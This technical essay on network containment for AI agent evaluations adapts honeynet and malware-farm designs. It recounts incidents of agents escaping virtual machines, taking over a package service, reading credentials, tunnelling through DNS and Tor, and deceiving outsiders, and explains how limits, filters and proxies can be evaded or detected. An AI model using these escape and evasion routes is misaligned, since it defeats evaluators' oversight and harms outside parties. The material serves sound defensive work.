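GQ also has a weak point that mattered little for the malware of its time. Its containment server handled traffic from infected machines and was also connected to the management network so it could restart those machines or return them to a clean state. An agent that took over the containment server could use that connection to attack the controls. An evaluator who copies the design should let the server send only a few fixed commands over that connection.

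### Virtual machines no longer contain the strongest agents

GQ's builders assumed that malware could not break out of its virtual machine, and their design depended on this assumption. Some of the switches that kept the VLANs apart were software running on the computers that hosted the virtual machines, so malware that escaped to one of those computers could have interfered with its switches.

Dinaburg (2026), in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, tested the assumption for the security company Trail of Bits. Dinaburg gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber the task of breaking out of a standard virtual machine and reading a flag on the host, the physical computer underneath. He counted three escapes, each against better-maintained software:

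- With the host as he normally kept it, the agent used a recently disclosed flaw in the host's operating system. The attack crashed the host after about an hour and did not read the flag, but Dinaburg had no doubt that a little more work would have finished it.
- After he installed all the updates for his version of Linux, the agent combined two flaws in the software that gives a virtual machine its network connection. Fixes existed for both but had not reached his version.
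- After he rebuilt the virtual machine software from the latest source code, with only the features he needed, the agent combined three previously unknown flaws with one that his version of Linux had not yet fixed.

The agent worked for hours with very little help. Dinaburg mainly had to restart the computer when it crashed.

Some of the conditions favoured the agent. Dinaburg had told it to escape, and he started it on the host with a login to the virtual machine, which probably made the host easier to study. He used an old version of Linux with some protections against hardware flaws switched off. The agent would probably have taken longer to escape to a better-defended host, but evaluators should not rely on that, because the agent needed new flaws for its last escape and found them.

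In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) quoted Dinaburg's conclusion and agreed that an ordinary virtual machine will not contain an agent. Simpler virtual machines may do better. InfoQ's *Repeated VM Escapes By GPT-5.6-Cyber Based Agents* (2026) reports that Firecracker, a virtual machine system with few features and so fewer places to attack, provided some containment, although vulnerabilities remained. The article recommends using small systems like Firecracker and patching quickly.

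Evaluators should plan for an agent that controls the host. Such an agent can switch off any network rule the host enforces, and it may be able to reach other sandboxes on the same computer. The gateway therefore has to be a separate machine that the host has no permission to configure.

Some malware stops working when it detects a virtual machine, so GQ's builders added the option of running specimens directly on small physical computers. They put each computer on its own VLAN and could wipe and reinstall one in about six minutes. An agent on such a computer has no virtual machine to escape from, so the network is its main way out. Using physical computers for thousands of runs is slow and expensive, and reinstalling the disk may not remove something an agent has hidden in the firmware, the built-in software that starts the computer. Physical computers may still be worth using for a small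 number of tests of the most capable models.

### Every permitted service is part of the boundary

In practice, an allowlist extends the boundary to include every service on it. Green (2026) notes in *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?* that OpenAI's package service was the only service on its agents' allowlist.

The gateway may allow sandboxes to connect to a package cache of this kind at only one address and port. But the program that receives those connections is large and complicated, and it has to interpret whatever the agent sends. If the program has a flaw, the agent may be able to run its own commands on the cache. Those commands would have the cache's network access, and the traffic at the gateway would look like ordinary traffic between a sandbox and a permitted service.

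An evaluator can work out the real boundary by listing the services a sandbox may contact, adding everything those services can contact, and repeating until the list stops growing. If the internet is on the list, the agent could reach it by exploiting only a few software flaws.

Name lookups are easy to forget because almost every program needs them. When a name server does not know a name, it usually asks other servers on the internet, ending with one that the domain's owner controls. The name in the request can carry a message to that owner, and the answer can carry one back. Green reports that in September 2026 OpenAI paused training of its latest internal model after an agent used this system to reach an outside chatbot. GQ's builders also left a possible route out, because they gave infected machines name servers that query the internet in this way by default.

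Four rules follow for the services inside a test network:

- **Permit few of them.** Each service adds code that an agent can attack, so each should have a reason to be there.
- **Isolate each one.** A service should run on its own machine, preferably with a fresh copy for every run. An agent that takes it over then gains nothing else, and later agents cannot find its messages.
- **Give them no onward access.** Staff can load a fixed set of packages before the test, from a side that the agent cannot reach. A name server can answer from a fixed list and refuse everything else.
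- **Keep reusable credentials out.** Each run should have its own login that works only for that run, and no service should store keys to other systems.

The Australian guidance, *Securing AI testing environments*, similarly recommends limited permissions and short-lived credentials that staff can revoke quickly. It also advises organisations to work out before a test how an agent could misuse its tools, permissions or network access. The list of systems the agent can reach is a good place to start.

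Internal services still need security updates, even if they have no route to the internet. According to Green, when OpenAI rebuilt its package service in July, it did not fix a flaw in the server's operating system that had been public for weeks.

### AISI's double block

After its July incident, AISI changed its controls with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cybersecurity agency. It now blocks outbound traffic in two places, inside the sandbox and through cloud network rules on the host, and it runs automated checks before each run. It announced the changes on 1 October 2026.

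An agent that gains enough control of its sandbox may be able to remove a network block inside it. Cloud providers generally enforce their network rules outside the machine the rules apply to, so an agent that escaped onto the host would also need permission to change the cloud account's settings. A second block in the cloud provider's network rules therefore adds protection against an escape, as long as the host does not hold credentials for that account.

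The honeywall applied two kinds of test at one place, so one could catch an attack that the other missed. AISI instead blocks traffic at two places, so that one block remains if an agent or a mistake removes the other. AISI's arrangement is better for agents that need no outside access, because it can stop an attack without recognising it. The main remaining danger is a mistake that affects both blocks, such as a faulty template that generates the settings for each. The checks before a run are the best chance of catching such a mistake.

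### Testing the boundary

The Honeynet Project told operators to test a honeywall by sending real traffic through it. The operator places a test computer outside the honeynet, connects from it to a honeypot and confirms that the connection appears in the log. The operator then sits at the honeypot's keyboard, because a remote login would leave traces for an intruder to find, and opens connections to the test computer until they exceed the limit. If the limit is 15, the log should show the firewall dropping the 16th. Finally, the operator uses test rules to trigger the inline filter.

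This procedure tests the gateway's actual behavior, which may differ from what is specified in its configuration file. One attempt to reach an outside address from inside a sandbox would have revealed Irregular's open connection. But the procedure covers only controls the operator knows about, so it would not reveal a forgotten second route.

GQ was harder to test because it let some traffic out. Kreibich and colleagues wanted a way to verify that their policies worked as intended, but they admitted that they had not built one and relied on indirect evidence. They used hourly and daily reports of how many connections received each verdict, since an unusual number of forwarded connections could point to a mistake. They also checked whether their addresses appeared on public spam blacklists.

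The researchers learned of one problem in June 2009, when a blacklist listed GQ's infected machines soon after they had been allowed to send a single harmless test message to a Gmail server. The malware identified itself to mail servers with a distinctive word that Google recognised. The researchers then stopped allowing even test messages. The policy had worked as written, so a tool that compared GQ's behaviour with its policies would have found nothing wrong.

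They wrote that, with tight containment, they could guarantee to prevent harm to others, which is hard to reconcile with their admission that they could not verify their policies. Their good record is evidence that careful people can run such a farm safely, but it does not guarantee safety. They suggested a tool that would read a policy and automatically generate traffic to test it.

An evaluation with no outside access is much easier to test, because any packet that gets out is a failure. The evaluator can run a test program in the same kind of sandbox as the agent, with the same permissions. The program should try to reach an outside computer by address and by name, over TCP and UDP, and through every permitted service. GQ recorded traffic at its outer connection to the internet as well as inside the farm. A recorder at the outer connection would show whether anything had escaped by a route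 the program's author had not considered. The evaluator should also stop the filter and confirm that traffic stops too. All of these checks should be run before each evaluation, since settings change.

A successful test shows only that the tested routes were closed. Dinaburg's rebuilt virtual machine would probably have passed any routine check, because nobody knew about the flaws the agent later used.

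### Whether a sandbox can be enough

Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, set out to assess other people's arguments about this question. His evidence is as much about the people who run sandboxes as about the software. He criticises OpenAI for leaving the agents' message board alone until the package service crashed. By 19 July, agents had administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and were reading cloud credentials. Green thinks the known incidents may be a small part of the total, and points out that agents were still escaping in September.

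This record is strong evidence that sandboxes as developers ran them in 2026 were not enough, but weaker evidence that no sandbox can be. Better design and a faster response could have prevented much of the damage OpenAI's agents did. Dinaburg's result is more troubling because he kept improving the software and the agent still got through, although he tested a single virtual machine with no separate gateway behind it.

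Sabin (2026) reports in *Forget the sandbox* that the security industry is looking beyond traditional sandboxes, and quotes Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, calling for systems with observable behaviour and testable limits. If every target and tool in a test is inside the network, a separate gateway with no outside route meets much of that demand. To get out, an agent would have to escape its virtual machine and then defeat a device that it has no permission to configure. If the test needs even one live internet service, the gateway has to let some traffic out, and the evaluator must decide how much to allow and what it may contain.

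## Limiting how many outbound connections are made

The simplest way to restrict outgoing traffic is to limit the number of connections. The honeywall allows each honeypot a set number of outbound connections and then blocks almost all further ones, whatever they contain. This worked well against intruders who needed thousands of connections to do much damage. A capable AI agent may need only a few, so an evaluator should treat a limit as a backup to other controls.

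### How the honeywall counts

The Honeynet Project gave each honeypot four separate allowances for outbound traffic: TCP, UDP, ICMP (the protocol "ping" uses to test whether a machine is reachable) and everything else, such as some kinds of encrypted tunnel. A honeypot that had used up its TCP allowance could still send the other kinds of traffic. The Project found the last category the most interesting, because an intruder who used an unusual protocol was probably trying something new.

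For TCP, the firewall counts only the opening of a connection, so an open connection can carry any amount of data without adding to the count. UDP has no connections, so the firewall counts packets between the same two addresses and ports as one exchange.

An attack that the inline filter blocks still uses up part of the allowance, because the firewall has already counted it. This errs on the side of safety, but the count measures what the intruder attempted, which may be more than what got out.

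When a honeypot reaches its limit, the firewall blocks new connections and then restores the allowance little by little. If *b* is the initial allowance and *r* is the rate at which the firewall restores it, the number of connections that can leave in time *t* is at most:

*b* + *rt*

The default limit is 15 outbound TCP connections a day. An intruder can open 15 at once and then one more every 96 minutes (24 hours / 15). This allows up to 30 connections in the first 24 hours, twice the stated daily limit, and up to 120 in the first week (15 + 7 × 15).

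The period of a connection limit matters as much as the number allowed. With a limit of 25 a day, which the Project uses as an example, a honeypot that has used its allowance gets about one new connection an hour, and at most 50 can leave in the first 24 hours. With a limit of 25 an hour, it gets one every 2.4 minutes, and up to 625 can leave in the first 24 hours.

The Project's manual, *Honeywall CDROM* (2005), gives a single command that sets the TCP limit to 30 and applies it immediately.

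Another way to apply a limit is with a sliding window, which counts the requests in the period up to the present. *DNS Amplification Attacks in the Wild* (van Unen, 2026), a bachelor's thesis from Delft University of Technology, uses this method. An attacker can get around a counter that resets to zero on a schedule by sending one burst just before the reset and another just after it. The table applies the three rules to a limit of 15 connections a day.

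| Rule | Most connections within a few minutes | Most connections in any 24 hours |
|---|---|---|
| The counter returns to zero at midnight | 30 | 30 |
| The allowance returns gradually, as in the honeywall | 15 | 30 |
| The firewall allows no more than 15 in the preceding 24 hours | 15 | 15 |

### What a limit stops

Limits work best against attacks that depend on many connections or packets. A machine scanning for victims may try thousands of addresses to find a few that are vulnerable, and one taking part in a flood has to keep sending packets.

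*A Honeyfarm Data Control Mechanism and Forensic Study* (Yin, Zhou and Yang, 2018) describes a "honeyfarm", a central pool of honeypots that receives attack traffic from several cities. An intruder took over one of the honeypots and aimed a password-guessing tool at a range of about 65,000 addresses. Under the honeywall's default limit on outbound connections, trying each address once would have taken about 12 years.

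Spam also depends on volume. An activity report from GQ, the malware farm, covers a machine infected with the Grum spam program. The machine connected 682 times to the server that gave it orders and tried to reach mail servers 144,997 times. GQ sent the mail traffic to an internal machine, so none of it reached a real mail server. A limit suits this kind of malware because the harmful connections outnumber the control connections, in this case by more than 200 to 1.

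A limit is less reliable against worms, programs that copy themselves from one machine to another. The worms that Kreibich and colleagues caught in early 2006 nearly all needed between two and eight connections to infect a machine. A limit of 15 connections therefore allows one to seven infections. This is close to the worst case, because GQ steered the worms towards machines they could infect, whereas a worm on the internet makes most of its connections to addresses where it finds nothing. Still, the Honeynet Project acknowledged that a worm could do harm within its first 15 connections, and added an inline filter partly for this reason. Yin and colleagues also objected that limits on the rate and number of connections cannot stop every outgoing attack.

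An intruder can find the limit by opening connections until they fail. The honeywall then restores the allowance gradually, which is a further clue, since few ordinary networks allow only one new connection every 96 minutes.

### Limits on destinations, volume and running time

GQ's safety filter needed both its overall limit and its per-destination limit to contain scans and floods. A scan may contact each address only once, so it would never reach the per-destination limit. A flood may damage a small server without exceeding the farm's overall limit.

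Kreibich and colleagues could also set GQ to shut down any infected machine that sent one recipient too many connection requests a minute. This is a stronger response than blocking only the extra connections, but a machine that has begun to flood someone is unlikely to do anything else the researchers want to let out.

*Studying Spamming Botnets Using Botlab* (John, Moshchuk and colleagues, 2009) reports that Botlab, the University of Washington's system for studying spam-sending botnets, limited how fast a program could open connections, how much data it could send and how long it could run. The honeywall lets an intruder send any amount of data over an open connection, which Botlab's data limit prevents. Together with the rate limit, the time limit caps the total number of connections, because a program that runs for time *T* can open at most *b* + *rT*. Without a time limit, a program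 could eventually open any number of connections, even at a very low rate.

Besides applying these limits, John and colleagues' Botlab dropped traffic to ports associated with known vulnerabilities and sent outgoing email to a fake mail server. Once the researchers were running a spam program continuously, they let out only traffic patterns that a person had judged safe, and applied the limits to those as well. This is a sensible use of limits, because people sometimes misjudge what is safe.

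The same researchers saw that a low limit might not be enough. They imagined a botnet whose ordinary messages were also attacks. A member of the botnet would read such a message as an instruction, but the message might take over any other machine that received it. Researchers could not safely let out even one such message without knowing which machine would receive it.

Another option is to limit packets. Honeybrid, a program for running honeynets, has a control module that stops accepting a honeypot's packets after a set number in a set time. Its sample configuration allows 1,000 packets in 600 seconds. At a typical maximum of 1,500 bytes a packet, that is about 1.5 megabytes every ten minutes, however many connections carry it. This would slow the theft of a large database, but it is still enough to send a malicious program or a few hundred messages.

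### AmpPot and replies that could join a flood

Some honeypots can harm outsiders just by replying to requests. In an amplification attack, an attacker sends small requests to public servers and forges the return address so that the servers send much larger replies to a victim. With enough servers, the replies overwhelm the victim's connection. In *AmpPot*, Krämer, Krupp and colleagues (2015) built honeypots that imitate such servers. Attackers would have no use for a honeypot that never replied, so it would record few attacks, but replying to every request would help flood the victim.

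AmpPot replies until it receives more than 10 requests a minute that appear to come from one address. It then stops answering that address and the rest of its 256-address range. After an hour it checks again, and resumes replying only if the requests have stopped. The limit separates attackers who are looking for servers, and usually send a few requests, from attackers who are using them. Covering the range helps because attackers sometimes flood all of its addresses to overwhelm the router in front of it.

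The limit applies to requests because the services AmpPot imitates use UDP, which opens no connections. It also directly protects the victim, because the requests in an attack appear to come from the victim's address. Counting requests by address therefore shows how much traffic each victim is about to get.

The 21 AmpPot honeypots recorded more than 1.5 million attacks in the first months of 2015. The researchers received four emails from victims. After they explained what the honeypots were, none of the victims claimed that the honeypots had caused damage. This is only modest evidence of safety, because someone under attack from thousands of servers is unlikely to write to the owner of each. The limit on replies is more reassuring, because an attacker who stayed just within it on all 21 honeypots could make them send a victim 210 replies a minute, which is very little for a flood.

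When each honeypot has its own limit, adding honeypots increases the total traffic that can reach one victim. Griffioen, Oosthoek and colleagues (2021) ran 549 honeypots for *Scan, Test, Execute*, and the same limit on each would have allowed 5,490 replies a minute to one victim. They instead used a central coordinator that tracked requests to every honeypot. Once it recognised an attack, it limited the honeypots' combined traffic to the victim to 0.5 megabits per second, which was less than 1/160 of the average internet connection by their estimate. The honeypots sent an average of 0.12 megabits per second.

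Griffioen and colleagues also worried that a fixed limit such as AmpPot's would give the honeypots away to attackers who test servers before using them. They therefore used a token bucket, which follows the same formula as the honeywall. Tokens drop into a bucket at a steady rate until it is full, and each outgoing packet uses one up. If the bucket is empty, the system drops the packet. They made the bucket large enough for a burst of 25 packets a second, 20% above the highest rate they had seen from attackers who were testing a server. In trials before the study, attackers kept using the honeypots. The size of the bucket determines what an attacker sees in a short test, and the refill rate determines how much traffic a victim receives in a long attack.

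### Why a few connections may be enough for an agent

All these designs rely on harmful activity making more connections than harmless activity, which may not be true of an AI agent. In AISI's July incident, the most serious acts were a proposed change to a software project and messages meant to deceive people. An agent could do these things with a handful of connections, well within an allowance of 15. Anthropic's Mythos 5 needed to upload only one malicious package to reach 15 outside systems, because the victims' machines downloaded it. The false tip to the police took only one message.

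Lowering the limit doesn't solve this. An agent that installs a common software tool may open dozens of connections to fetch the packages the tool needs, so a limit of 15 a day could stop ordinary work and still leave room for an attack. When the software is hosted inside the network, the right limit for most tests is zero.

A connection count can understate an agent's activity because a modern web connection can carry hundreds of requests. An agent might search a site, create an account and post messages while the gateway counts one connection. The gateway cannot count requests inside an encrypted connection, so the evaluator has to count them at a proxy that can read them. Requests that send something, such as a form or a file, should have a much smaller allowance than requests that only fetch a page.

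Relays also weaken per-destination limits. The agent in AISI's test got around some of GitHub's restrictions by using Tor, a network that hides the origin of traffic by passing it through a series of other people's machines. A gateway can detect the address of the first machine but not the final destination, so an agent could contact many outsiders while appearing to have one connection to one address.

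Shared services inside the test network have a similar effect. When a package service fetches something from the internet for an agent, the gateway counts the connection against the service rather than the agent. The service would therefore have to enforce any per-agent limit, and an agent that took control of the service, as OpenAI's agents did, could switch the limit off.

### Limits per agent add up

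If an evaluator limits each agent's connections separately, a limit that is strict for one agent can be loose for the whole evaluation, because the total grows with the number of agents. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes were involved in OpenAI's July incident. If each of 1,200 agents could open 15 connections at once, together they could open 18,000. With the honeywall's refill rate, they could open a total of 36,000 in the first 24 hours. In general, if each of *n* agents can open *b* connections at once and the limit refills at rate *r*, together they can open *n*(*b* + *rt*) connections in time *t*.

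John and colleagues warned of the same effect in botnets, where traffic that is harmless from one machine can become a flood when thousands send it. Agents could cause such a flood without planning to. If an evaluator gives the same task to 1,200 agents and many of them decide the same website might have the answer, that site could receive thousands of visits in a few minutes.

An evaluator that allows outside connections therefore needs three limits:

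- **A limit per agent** stops one run from scanning or flooding on its own, and shows staff which run to look at.
- **A limit per destination** protects each outsider from all the agents together.
- **A total limit** applies to the whole evaluation, however many agents are running.

If all traffic passes through one gateway, the gateway can enforce all three. An evaluation spread over several gateways needs something like Griffioen and colleagues' coordinator. If a gateway loses contact with the coordinator, it should block traffic, because it can no longer track how much of the total the others have used.

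Evaluators also have to decide whose limit a connection counts toward. Yin and colleagues' honeyfarm creates a new honeypot whenever a worm tries to infect another machine. To keep worms from using up its hardware, it allowed each attack source to cause the creation of at most 128 honeypots, directly or indirectly. The fastest worm reached that limit in about 50 seconds. An evaluator could similarly count any helper agents' connections toward the limit of the run that started the helpers, so that an agent couldn't get a new allowance by starting another helper.

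Under a total limit, one busy agent can use up the allowance and spoil the other runs. Agents could even use the limit to signal to one another, since an exhausted allowance reveals that others have been making connections. Reserving part of the total for each agent reduces both problems.

### What limits are still good for

A limit is most useful when something else has failed. If someone leaves a connection open by mistake, as happened in Irregular's tests, a limit at the gateway would still prevent a large scan or flood, but it probably would not prevent a break-in at one poorly protected website.

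Limits also give people time to respond. If *t* is the time between an agent's first outside connection and the moment somebody stops it, the honeywall's formula allows the agent at most *b* + *rt* connections. AISI's agents began acting against outsiders on 25 July, and the alert came on 28 July. Over those three days, the honeywall's default would have let each agent open 60 connections. Staff ended all the runs within an hour of the alert, so if it had come with the first connection, each agent could have opened 15.

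So the initial allowance matters most to an evaluator who can respond quickly. An allowance of 1 with the same refill rate would permit one connection in the first hour and 46 in three days. The honeywall started with a larger allowance because intruders would have lost interest in a machine that could hardly connect to anything, whereas an agent in an evaluation has a task to do however small the allowance is.

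Counting outbound connections also gives the operator a warning. The Honeynet Project treated outbound connections in the firewall's log as the first sign that an intruder had begun to attack others, and used a program that watched the log and emailed the operator. An evaluator whose agents have no reason to connect outside should set an alert for the first attempt, before the limit is reached.

Where some connections are normal, a threshold for each agent can miss a coordinated effort. In van Unen's study, 502 addresses sent requests to a honeypot over 11 days. The study used AmpPot's rule that 100 requests in a row from one address counted as an attack. Five addresses crossed that threshold, and only one of them behaved like a real attacker. A coordinated group kept sending a request that produced a reply 28 times its size, but no member of the group reached 100. Alerts on combined totals,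 and on many agents making the same unusual request, would have a better chance of catching agents that work together. AISI's alert was based on the type of traffic rather than a count. Its security team noticed that data was leaving through Tor, which an evaluation had little reason to use.

The evaluator must also decide what happens when an agent reaches the connection limit. The honeywall drops any further connections, which suited researchers who wanted the intruder to stay. But a persistent agent may respond to blocked connections by looking for another way out, as an OpenAI model did when its proxy failed. Pausing the run when the agent reaches the limit is safer, because a person can then review what the agent has been doing before it continues.

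## Inspecting, blocking and altering traffic in transit

A connection limit applies equally to a file download and a break-in. The honeywall's second layer, an inline filter called snort_inline, reads each packet and stops those that match a known attack. It can therefore block an attack on the first connection, which a limit of 15 connections a day cannot. But it works only if the attack has been seen before and the filter can read the traffic, and neither is a safe assumption with a capable AI agent. Evaluators who have to allow some outside access are better off listing the few kinds of request an agent may make and blocking everything else.

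### How snort_inline handles a packet

The program Snort compares network traffic with a list of rules and raises an alert when a packet matches one. Each rule describes a known attack by its signature, usually a sequence of bytes that appears in the attack. Ordinary Snort examines copies of packets, so the attack may arrive before the alert goes out. Jed Haile modified Snort to work in the path of the traffic, where it can stop the attack.

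*Network Inline Data Modification*, a 2005 book chapter, explains the mechanism:

1. The Linux firewall receives an outbound packet and puts it in a queue instead of forwarding it.
2. snort_inline takes the packet from the queue and compares it with the rules.
3. snort_inline returns the packet with a verdict, which is to pass it or drop it. It may also change the packet's contents first.
4. The firewall carries out the verdict.

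McMillen's *Release of snort_inline-1.9.1* describes three types of rule that the filter can use to block a packet. A "drop" rule discards the packet and logs it. A "reject" rule also tells the sender that the connection has failed. An "sdrop" rule discards the packet without logging it, which is a poor choice for an evaluation because each blocked attack is evidence about the agent. The filter applies all three before any rule that lets traffic pass, so a careless "pass" rule cannot cancel a block.

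The order of the firewall's rules matters too. Scholz (2003) warned users on the Snort mailing list that once snort_inline has given its verdict on a packet, the firewall ignores any later rules. A connection limit placed after the filter therefore has no effect. Jooste (2003), in *A 2nd Generation Honeynet*, describes a gateway that avoids this problem. It first drops packets with forged source addresses and packets aimed at the organisation's own router and firewall, then limits new connections, and only then queues packets for the filter.

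Jooste's gateway exempted some traffic from the limit, including name lookups sent to the internet provider's server. This made sense for a honeypot, which must make many lookups to seem normal. But an agent could use the exemption to send out unlimited messages hidden in the names it looked up, and an attack signature would be unlikely to match them.

### Which rules the filter loads

Snort's standard rules protect the network they run on, so they detect incoming attacks. Honeynet operators want to protect everyone else, so they reverse these rules. A rule that matched an attack from the internet on the owner's web server then matches an attack from a honeypot on any web server. A useful side effect is that an intruder can still download a tool that contains an attack, because the filter checks only outbound traffic for attacks.

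The operator also leaves out most of the standard rules, because many of them flag traffic that is merely interesting, such as a ping or a simple request for a web page. This does no harm when the only result is an alert. The Honeynet Project warned that if the filter blocked all such traffic, the intruder would again be unable to do anything outbound. It recommended loading only rules for actual attacks, and told each organisation to review them because definitions of an attack differ.

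The Project published a starter set of Snort-Inline rules in January 2003. The announcement, *Rules for Snort-Inline* (mike, 2003), described the set as experimental and as covering the minimum of attacks that honeynets should consider dropping. The Project planned to add rules as people identified new attacks, so the set would always lag behind them.

Modern programs such as the widely used Suricata do the same job. According to Suricata's *Setting up IPS/inline for Linux*, it drops matching packets when one setting is "ips", but acts as a plain bridge and drops nothing when that setting is "tap". Configuring the filter to block all traffic if it crashes doesn't protect against choosing "tap" by accident, because the program is still running normally. An operator has to send a test attack to find out whether the filter is blocking.

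### Dropping an attack or disarming it

When snort_inline drops a packet carrying an attack, the intruder's tool gets no reply and eventually times out. An intruder who sees this happen with every attack, while ordinary web pages still load, can work out that something is inspecting the traffic.

Alternatively, the filter can overwrite some of the bytes that make the attack work and send the packet on, so that the attack reaches its target but does nothing. The Honeynet Project thought intruders would find this harder to detect, because they would see their attacks arrive but couldn't tell why they failed. *Network Inline Data Modification* likewise ranks altering content as stealthier than disconnecting the attacker's machine, blocking an address or breaking off individual connections, because each of those visibly interrupts service.

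When snort_inline replaces text in a packet, the new text must be exactly as long as the old, because TCP numbers the bytes in a connection. The chapter's demonstration changes a request for a nonexistent file, "nofile.html", into a request for an existing one, "index1.html". Both names have 11 characters. The filter must also recalculate the packet's checksum, a number computed from its contents that the receiver uses to detect damage. Even then, the receiving program may be unable to interpret the result. In one test, Google's server immediately broke off the connection when "HTTP/1.1" in a web request was changed to "0000/1.1".

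The honeywall records traffic at its internal interface, before the filter alters it, so its logs contain the original, working attack. The Honeynet Project therefore told operators to watch the external interface during a test to confirm that the filter was altering the traffic. It also told them to switch off the test rules afterwards, because intruders could run the same tests.

Yin and colleagues designed their honeyfarm to use replacement on inbound rather than outbound traffic. Their gateway could disarm known attacks so that intruders would give up on those and try ones that nobody had recorded.

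Evaluators have good reason not to disarm an agent's outbound attacks by altering the packets. If an attack fails without explanation, a persistent agent is likely to try another, which the filter may not recognise. A disarmed attack also still reaches a stranger's computer, where the malformed data may crash the receiving program. Evaluators do not need the secrecy that altering a packet offers, so they should drop it, log it and treat it as a sign that the run has gone wrong.

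### How much gets past the filter

The filter and the connection limit work better together than either does alone. Suppose the limit allows *N* attack connections and the filter recognises a share *c* of attacks. The average number that get through is:

*N*(1 − *c*)

With *N* = 15 and *c* = 0.9, this comes to 1.5. The honeywall counts blocked attacks towards the limit too, so an intruder cannot keep trying until one succeeds. These numbers are illustrative, as nobody has measured *c* for an AI agent's attacks. The table shows how the result changes with *c* if the filter has the same chance of recognising each attack, independently of the others.

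| Share recognised (*c*) | Average that get through, of 15 | Chance that at least one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.15 | 14% |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | 79% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | over 99% |
| 0 | 15 | 100% |

A filter that detects nine attacks in ten would probably let at least one of the 15 through. That is still a large improvement against a worm that infects one machine at a time, but it gives little protection against an agent that needs only one successful break-in.

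Assuming independence is also optimistic. If all 15 connections carry the same attack, the filter recognises either all of them or none. An average of 1.5 still get out, but there is now a 90% chance that none do and a 10% chance that all 15 do. An agent that varies its attacks will tend to end up with one that works, so the filter may recognise a smaller share of its later attempts than of its first ones.

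The total also grows with the number of agents. If 1,200 agents each have an allowance of 15, the same filter would let out 1,800 attacks on average.

For an attack that nobody has seen, *c* is close to zero. The Honeynet Project could accept this weakness because its intruders mostly used other people's tools, but it is serious when a test partly measures a model's ability to find new vulnerabilities. OpenAI's agents left their test environment in July 2026 through a flaw that OpenAI had not known about, so no rule could have described it. The agents also used login credentials that people had exposed in public. An attacker with a stolen password may not need a flaw, and the login looks the same on the network as one by the password's owner.

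A signature filter is still worth having wherever an evaluation has to permit outside traffic. It takes few resources, and a match is strong evidence that an agent is attacking someone. But evaluators should expect it to catch only known attacks.

### What encryption hides

The filter can match only bytes it can read. Most web traffic is now encrypted with TLS, so the gateway can often read the website's name but not which page the agent requested or what it sent. A rule that permits GitHub by name therefore lets an agent download a tool, but also lets it try to deceive people by proposing malicious changes to their projects.

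Honeynet builders got around encryption by recording activity on the honeypot itself. The Honeynet Project's tool, Sebek, was a hidden addition to the operating system that captured data after the machine had decrypted it. Yin and colleagues used it when an intruder installed an encrypted login service on one of their honeypots. Their packet analysers could not read the session, but Sebek's keystroke log showed that the intruder had downloaded a password-guessing tool.

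Sebek recorded intruders' actions but could not block them. It also depended on staying hidden. An agent with full control of its sandbox might find and disable such a tool, so evaluators need a way to inspect encrypted traffic from outside the sandbox.

An intercepting proxy provides one. To see how it works, it helps to know how TLS establishes who is at the other end. A website presents a certificate, a file that ties the site's name to a cryptographic key. An organisation called a certificate authority signs the certificate, and the visitor's computer checks the signature against a list of authorities that it trusts. The evaluator creates a private authority and adds it to that list in each sandbox. Then:

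1. The agent tries to connect to a website, and the gateway sends the connection to the proxy.
2. The proxy presents its own certificate for that site, signed by the evaluator's authority. The sandbox accepts it.
3. The proxy decrypts the request and checks it against the rules.
4. If the rules permit the request, the proxy opens a second encrypted connection to the real site and passes the request on. It handles the reply in the same way.

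Interception lets the proxy apply rules to the full address of a page, the type of request and the data the agent sends, but it has three drawbacks.

**The proxy becomes a target** because it holds every password and access token that passes through it in readable form, and it has to interpret whatever an agent sends. It also holds the key that signs its certificates, and anyone who stole that key could impersonate any website to every machine that trusts the evaluator's certificate authority. The evaluator should therefore create a new authority for each evaluation, install it only in the sandboxes and delete it afterwards.

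**Some software refuses the certificate.** It will report an error because it has its own list of trusted authorities or accepts only one particular certificate for a given site. Letting its traffic through unread would give an agent a way around the inspection, so it is safer for the evaluator to supply a different tool or a copy of what the program would have fetched.

**The agent can detect the proxy.** A certificate includes the name of the authority that signed it, so an agent that inspects the proxy's certificate will find the evaluator's authority. This may matter in a test of how an agent behaves when it thinks nobody is watching, but it matters little in a capability test, where the evaluator can tell the agent about the proxy.

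A proxy also has no effect on traffic that bypasses it. AISI added one to hide its internal addresses from the OpenClaw agent, but the agent connected directly to the outside services and read AISI's domain name in their certificates. An inspecting proxy would have failed in the same way, so the gateway has to block every outbound connection except the proxy's.

If an agent encrypts a file before uploading it, even a proxy that inspects all traffic can't identify the contents. No rule about content can help with that, so the evaluator has to decide whether to permit uploads at all.

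### Permitting kinds of request

GQ, the malware farm, blocked all traffic by default and allowed only narrow exceptions, the opposite of snort_inline's approach. To find the exceptions, Kreibich and colleagues first sent all traffic from a new specimen to a sink server, an internal machine that accepts any traffic without answering meaningfully. They identified the requests the specimen used to fetch its commands, allowed only those, and repeated the process until the specimen could fetch its commands but do nothing else outside the farm.

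HTTP, the web's protocol, has several types of request, including GET, which asks for a page, and POST, which sends data such as a completed form. If a specimen used GET requests to fetch its orders from pages with similar paths (the part of a web address after the site's name), the researchers might permit only GET requests for paths of that kind, rather than all web traffic.

The Storm botnet showed why this effort was worthwhile. In 2008 the researchers ran Storm machines that relayed orders, and permitted only the web traffic that carried those orders. In June, file-transfer connections began arriving at the sink server. Somebody was using the machines to log in to other people's websites with known passwords, download a page, insert malicious code and upload it again. GQ blocked all of this, although nobody had expected it and articles at the time often said that such machines took no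 part in attacks.

Attack signatures would probably have missed the attack, because the attacker had valid passwords and used an ordinary file-transfer service in the ordinary way. A signature filter blocks only traffic that someone has recognised as bad, whereas GQ blocked everything except the traffic someone had recognised as necessary. GQ's approach is a much better default for AI agents, because evaluators can describe what an agent needs more reliably than they can predict what it might try.

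But evaluators should work out the list of permitted requests from the task, rather than by watching traffic as GQ's operators did. Malware tends to repeat the same kind of request, so watching it reveals a pattern. An agent's requests in one run are a poor guide to those in the next, because it writes new ones for each problem. If the task needs a certain version of a tool, the proxy can permit the address of that file.

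Narrow rules also require traffic that the operators can read. In one of GQ's activity reports, GQ filtered the contents of 788 web connections from a machine infected with the Rustock spam program, but forwarded another 287 on the port for encrypted web traffic. The operators had presumably judged these to be requests for orders, but they could not have applied a rule about paths because they could not read the connections.

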